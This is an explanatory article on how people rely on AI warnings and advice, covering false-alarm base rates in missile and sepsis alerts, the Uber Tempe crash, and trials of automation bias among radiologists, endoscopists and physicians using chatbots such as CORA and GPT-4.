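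Phua proposes that governments ask four questions before they act on an AI-supported warning: whether others can see the response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off later options. An internal alert passes easily, but a public deployment may not. The proposal is useful because it doesn't require slowing the sensors down. It helps less in a missile attack, when there may be no time for reversible steps.

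Past alarms show why the time between detection and action matters. In 1983 Soviet warning systems made a perception error and falsely indicated a possible incoming missile attack. The alarm did not automatically lead to a decision to strike back, which left room for people to interpret the detection and correct it. In the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, the detected launch was real, but Russian leaders had to judge whether it was a threat. Phua cautions that neither episode shows that AI will cause similar crises.

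### How often an alarm is true

Even a very accurate warning system will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the probability of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of periods without one. In a million such periods there would be 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99. In the other 999,900 periods it gives 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore

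99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. The next table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Probability of attack | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 0.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 49.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50.0% |

Perfect detection makes almost no difference to the share of alarms that are true. That share rises to about half if the false-alarm rate falls a hundredfold, or if a severe crisis has already made an attack a hundred times as likely. The sensor can't supply that context, so someone has to judge whether the other side has a reason to attack now and whether other evidence also suggests an attack.

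A second system with the same accuracy would also help. If both give an alarm, the probability of an attack rises from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and a third alarm raises it to 99 per cent. This holds only if the systems' errors are independent. If one unusual event can trigger false alarms in all three systems, their agreement adds little evidence, as when several chatbots missed the same fracture.

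A 1 per cent chance of an attack may still justify some responses. Let M be the harm of failing to respond to a real attack, and F the harm of responding to a false one. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, responding is worthwhile when

M / F > (1 − p) / p

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 101. Waking more officers to check the data does very little harm if the alarm is false, so the ratio easily exceeds 101 and the alarm justifies waking them. Launching missiles at a country that has not attacked would be a catastrophe about as bad as the one the warning is supposed to prevent, so the ratio can't come close to 101 and the same alarm doesn't justify a launch.

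Uber's engineers faced a smaller version of this choice. They added the one-second delay because a false alarm that makes a car brake sharply can cause a rear-end collision. But a car at 43 mph travels about 63 feet in a second, and hitting a pedestrian is usually far worse than braking for nothing. Waiting to interpret the alarm was therefore a poor choice in Tempe, though it is sensible in nuclear warning, where a false response could start a war.

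Hospital alarms fall in between. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients on a ward develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an alert detects 4 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the other 95. About 30 per cent of its alerts would be true. That share is far higher than in the missile example, mainly because sepsis on a ward is much more common than a nuclear attack. A nurse can also examine the patient before anyone starts treatment, but staff would still have to check about two false alerts for every true one.

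### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study failures, so their reports seldom include how many times a system handled the same situation correctly. For example, 20 citations in Austin would mean a violation at one stopped school bus in ten if Waymo's cars met 200 of them before December 2025, but one in a thousand if they met 20,000. Neither the recall notice nor the news reports give the number of buses the cars met. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board compared the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the notice omits those rates too.

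The number of reported failures also depends on how closely vehicles are monitored. The Austin bus in the January incident had external cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. A district without such cameras might report fewer violations even if human and automated drivers there passed stopped buses just as often.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the number of incidents with autonomous vehicles by the miles they drove in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time, while the rate per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, so the data don't show that driving became safer or more dangerous, but they do show that accounting for mileage can change the direction of a trend. The average rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is itself doubtful, because the incidents came from several places and the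 miles only from California, and the count included near misses that a human driver would never report to the police.

A long record without accidents can make a system look safer than it is. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. In that time, the company either did not discover that its software could lose a pedestrian's path whenever her label changed, or did not correct the problem. The fault may have occurred many times when the pedestrian was out of the vehicle's path, or when an operator braked in time.

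Logs from such uneventful trips would be the best way to find out which level fails most often. An engineer could compare each prediction with where the person or vehicle went a few seconds later, whether or not anyone was in danger. Accident reports can't replace that comparison, because they include only errors that coincided with bad timing and often with an inattentive human.

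## Experiments on people who rely on AI readings

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's operator had often seen the software work on the same route. People judge an AI system largely by the results they can check, and detection is usually the easiest to check. A passenger can see whether the car's display shows the school bus, and a doctor can see whether the box on an X-ray surrounds a real shadow. It may take much longer to find out whether the system interpreted either one correctly.

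### What a correct detection tells the user

Suppose a system detects 98 per cent of hazards, correctly interprets 75 per cent of those it detects, and correctly predicts what happens next for 70 per cent of those it interprets correctly. The share of hazards for which it gets all three steps right is

0.98 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.51

or about 51 per cent. A better sensor that raised detection to 99.9 per cent would add only one point. Raising correct interpretation from 75 to 85 per cent would add about seven.

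When a user confirms that the system has detected a hazard, the chance that its whole account is right rises only from 51.5 to 52.5 per cent. But a user who has seen 98 out of 100 detections succeed may expect the system's interpretations to be about as good. That assumption would often be fair for a human colleague, but not for a system with uneven abilities.

Using an AI system for a long time doesn't necessarily correct a person's impression of it. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. Researchers later checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out either figure.

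### Endsley's work on automation

People who oversee an AI system need to understand the system as well as the situation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes understanding the system as awareness of its status, its current and likely future performance, and the information it has. For example, a doctor using a chatbot needs to know whether it received the scan or only the report.

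People also become less aware of the situation as the degree of automation rises, even while the automation is working well, according to a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that is summarised in slides published by the National Academies. Christopher Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, calls a related pattern the lumberjack effect, in which automation improves performance in routine situations but can lead to worse disasters in unusual ones.

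Endsley applied this research to AI in a 2023 article on its "ironies", which Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, presents as five paradoxes. She argues that people have trouble understanding AI systems and adapting to them, and can't easily see the systems' limits and biases, which can then bias their own decisions. They also find it hard to judge how reliable a system is. Improving the system may not solve this, because people get regular practice at catching errors when a system fails once in ten cases, but almost none when it fails once in a thousand.

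### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists using a simulated AI system. The radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category after seeing the system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

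| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right, although the evidence against the suggestion was on the screen. The drop of 37 to 60 points overstates the harm because it compares bad advice with good advice, and radiologists working alone would presumably have scored somewhere in between. Sánchez adds that a 30 per cent error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

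A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity to cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

Expertise gave more protection against AI errors in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both with and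 without AI.

The result comes from too few readers to show that experts are immune to incorrect AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Experts probably resist such advice best when they can settle the question by looking at the image, as with an artery that merely branches unusually.

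People follow bad advice from other people as well as from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Checking a language model's diagnosis and the reasons it gives takes more work than checking a box on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

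The physicians who could see only unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who could see advice with inserted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's score also covers three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases that contained them. Consulting the chatbot was voluntary, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group did so.

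Training didn't prevent automation bias in the trial, but there was no untrained group, so the trial can't show whether training reduced it. Everyone also worked with a chatbot. As with the mammograms, the 14 points are therefore the difference between good and bad advice, and the harm from bad advice compared with no advice may have been smaller.

### Doctors with and without a chatbot

Three trials led by Stanford researchers compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who couldn't, and also scored GPT-4 alone. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues), tested 50 physicians on difficult diagnostic cases. The second, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), asked 92 physicians what to do next in five cases with no single right answer, such as a lump found by chance in a patient's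 lung.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that compares its own diagnoses with the doctor's and comments on where they disagree. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own answers.

| Trial | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
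| Next steps, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis and next steps, 70 doctors | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |

In the first trial, access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from −4 to 8 points, which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Access helped doctors in the other two trials, but GPT-4 alone still had the highest average each time. Its lead over assisted doctors in those two trials was small enough to be due to chance.

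The gains are also less certain than they look. In the trial on next steps, the marking again favoured long answers, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the gain. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. In the third trial, the 75 per cent baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI, so some of their improvement to 82 per cent may come from having a second chance to think about the case.

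Jonathan Chen, a senior researcher on the trials, had said for years that people and computers together would outperform either alone. He told Cohen in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that the second trial made him think more critically about what each is good at.

### Why the pair can do worse than the machine

A doctor and an AI system together can outperform either alone only if they make different mistakes and the doctor can tell which of them is right when they disagree. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how hard the second condition is to meet.

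Researchers built CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The breakdown below combines the study's counts.

| First answers | Decisions | Physician's final answer correct |
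| --- | --- | --- |
| Both correct | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA correct | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician correct | 48 | 31 |
| Neither correct | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 (82.6%) |

CORA was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. Choosing the right side in every disagreement would have given them 692 correct answers, or 94 per cent. They had knowledge that CORA lacked, but they didn't use it selectively enough. They accepted good advice about 64 per cent of the time and resisted bad advice at almost the same rate.

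CORA was right in most disagreements, so the physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. At the rate they rejected bad advice, they would have needed to accept good advice about 85 per cent of the time to match CORA's accuracy. A hospital might still prefer the physicians' decisions if CORA's rare errors were much more dangerous than theirs, but a count of correct answers doesn't measure how dangerous the errors are.

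Nobody has established why the doctors in the first Stanford trial gained so little from a chatbot that scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

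Sánchez offers a hypothesis that would also explain why AI helps more reliably in mammography and colonoscopy, where the software points to a place on the image and the doctor can easily check it by looking. Checking a diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctors who most need help are the least able to recognise good advice. This is plausible, but the mammography experiment counts somewhat against it, because radiologists accepted wrong BI-RADS categories even though they could look at the image. However, a BI-RADS category is an interpretation, so it is harder to check by looking than the presence of a polyp.

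### Loss of skill after regular use

Regular help could also make people worse at working alone. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced software for marking polyps. They compared only procedures done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

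The researchers analysed existing records and didn't assign anyone to use AI, so other factors may have affected the results, such as differences between the patients in the two periods, the season or another change at the centres. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

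A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
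| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors' higher final rate therefore isn't evidence that they learned from the software. The trial also can't rule out a loss among experienced doctors, because the lower end of its confidence interval corresponds to a fall of about 5 points from 28.3 per cent, close to the 6-point fall seen in Poland.

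The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm. In one earlier trial, much of the software's benefit came from finding small adenomas. If doctors had stopped looking carefully for these, their detection rate might fall by the Polish measure but not by the Norwegian one.

It isn't clear whether experienced or inexperienced doctors benefit more while the software is on. In Norway only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with it. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of the same product, found a significant gain among experts but not among less experienced doctors. The experts found adenomas in 59.9 per cent of patients with the software, compared with 47.3 per cent without it.

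### Showing the evidence

According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), doctors' scepticism about language models often comes from not being able to see how a model obtained the evidence for its conclusion. Providing sources should therefore increase trust, but decisions improve only if trust increases more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, whatever they thought of the answer itself. Physicians who had been wrong accepted CORA's correct answer in 93 of 121 cases (77 per cent) when they judged at least one source supportive, and in 17 of 50 (34 per cent) when they judged none supportive. But when CORA was wrong, apparent support made physicians less likely to keep their own correct answer. They kept it in 8 of 23 cases with a source they judged supportive and in 23 of 25 without one.

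The study shows that a citation is a poor safeguard against a wrong answer that appears to have support. These comparisons don't prove that the sources caused the decisions, because no group saw CORA's answers without sources. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding pictures meant to explain the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

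### A reliability rating for each case

The clearest improvement in decisions comes from a trial that warned doctors about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

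The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The ratings may also work less well on errors that AI models make on their own. Researchers wrote the errors in this trial, so other models had no particular reason to share them. But chatbots from different companies share many mistakes on medical images, so a wrong reading of a scan could still get a favorable rating.

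The rating covered each recommendation as a whole. Separate ratings for detection, interpretation and projection could help a user decide what to check. In the example where these stages have success rates of 98, 75 and 70 per cent, correcting every detection error would raise the overall rate from 51 to only 52.5 per cent. Correcting every interpretation error would raise it to 69 per cent, and correcting every projection error would raise it to 73.5 per cent.

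None of the trials described here tested separate ratings. Such ratings would help only if they were accurate, and they may not be, since leading models give wrong readings of scans with high confidence. RSNA, a radiology society, reports that Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these ideas.

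Higher confidence after seeing AI output can be a warning sign, because it can come from trusting the AI without any improvement in the reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they often said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

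### Asking for a human reading first

The Stanford-led trial found no clear advantage in having doctors answer before they saw the AI's analysis, although answering first gave them something to compare it with. Doctors who answered first scored 82 per cent overall, against 85 per cent for those who saw the AI's analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

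The trial didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether answering first protects against automation bias. The CORA study gives some indication, because every physician answered first. Physicians still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

Seeing the doctor's answer first can also make the AI's second opinion less independent. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it received the case and the answer in the same message. Cohen reports that in a later check of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes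 the same problem in simulated cases. A simple precaution is to give the model only the patient's record and save its answer before anyone shows it the doctor's.

Participants liked working with the AI in either order. The share open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91 per cent before the trial to 99 per cent after it. Their scores also rose, but the survey alone couldn't have shown that, because people can become more willing to use a system even if it doesn't help them.

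### Letting the system abstain

A system that gives no answer can't mislead anyone, but it also withholds correct answers. None of these trials tested abstention, but the CORA results allow a rough estimate for one version, in which CORA gives no answer whenever a physician would judge none of its sources supportive. The physicians would have avoided 2 of the 17 cases in which they replaced a correct answer with CORA's wrong one, but would have lost 17 of the 110 corrections they made with its help.

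This rule would work badly because physicians already resisted most of the wrong answers that lacked support. The other 15 harmful changes followed answers whose sources looked convincing. To prevent those, the system would have to abstain even when its sources appeared to support the answer, so it would need a measure of reliability that doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer looks.
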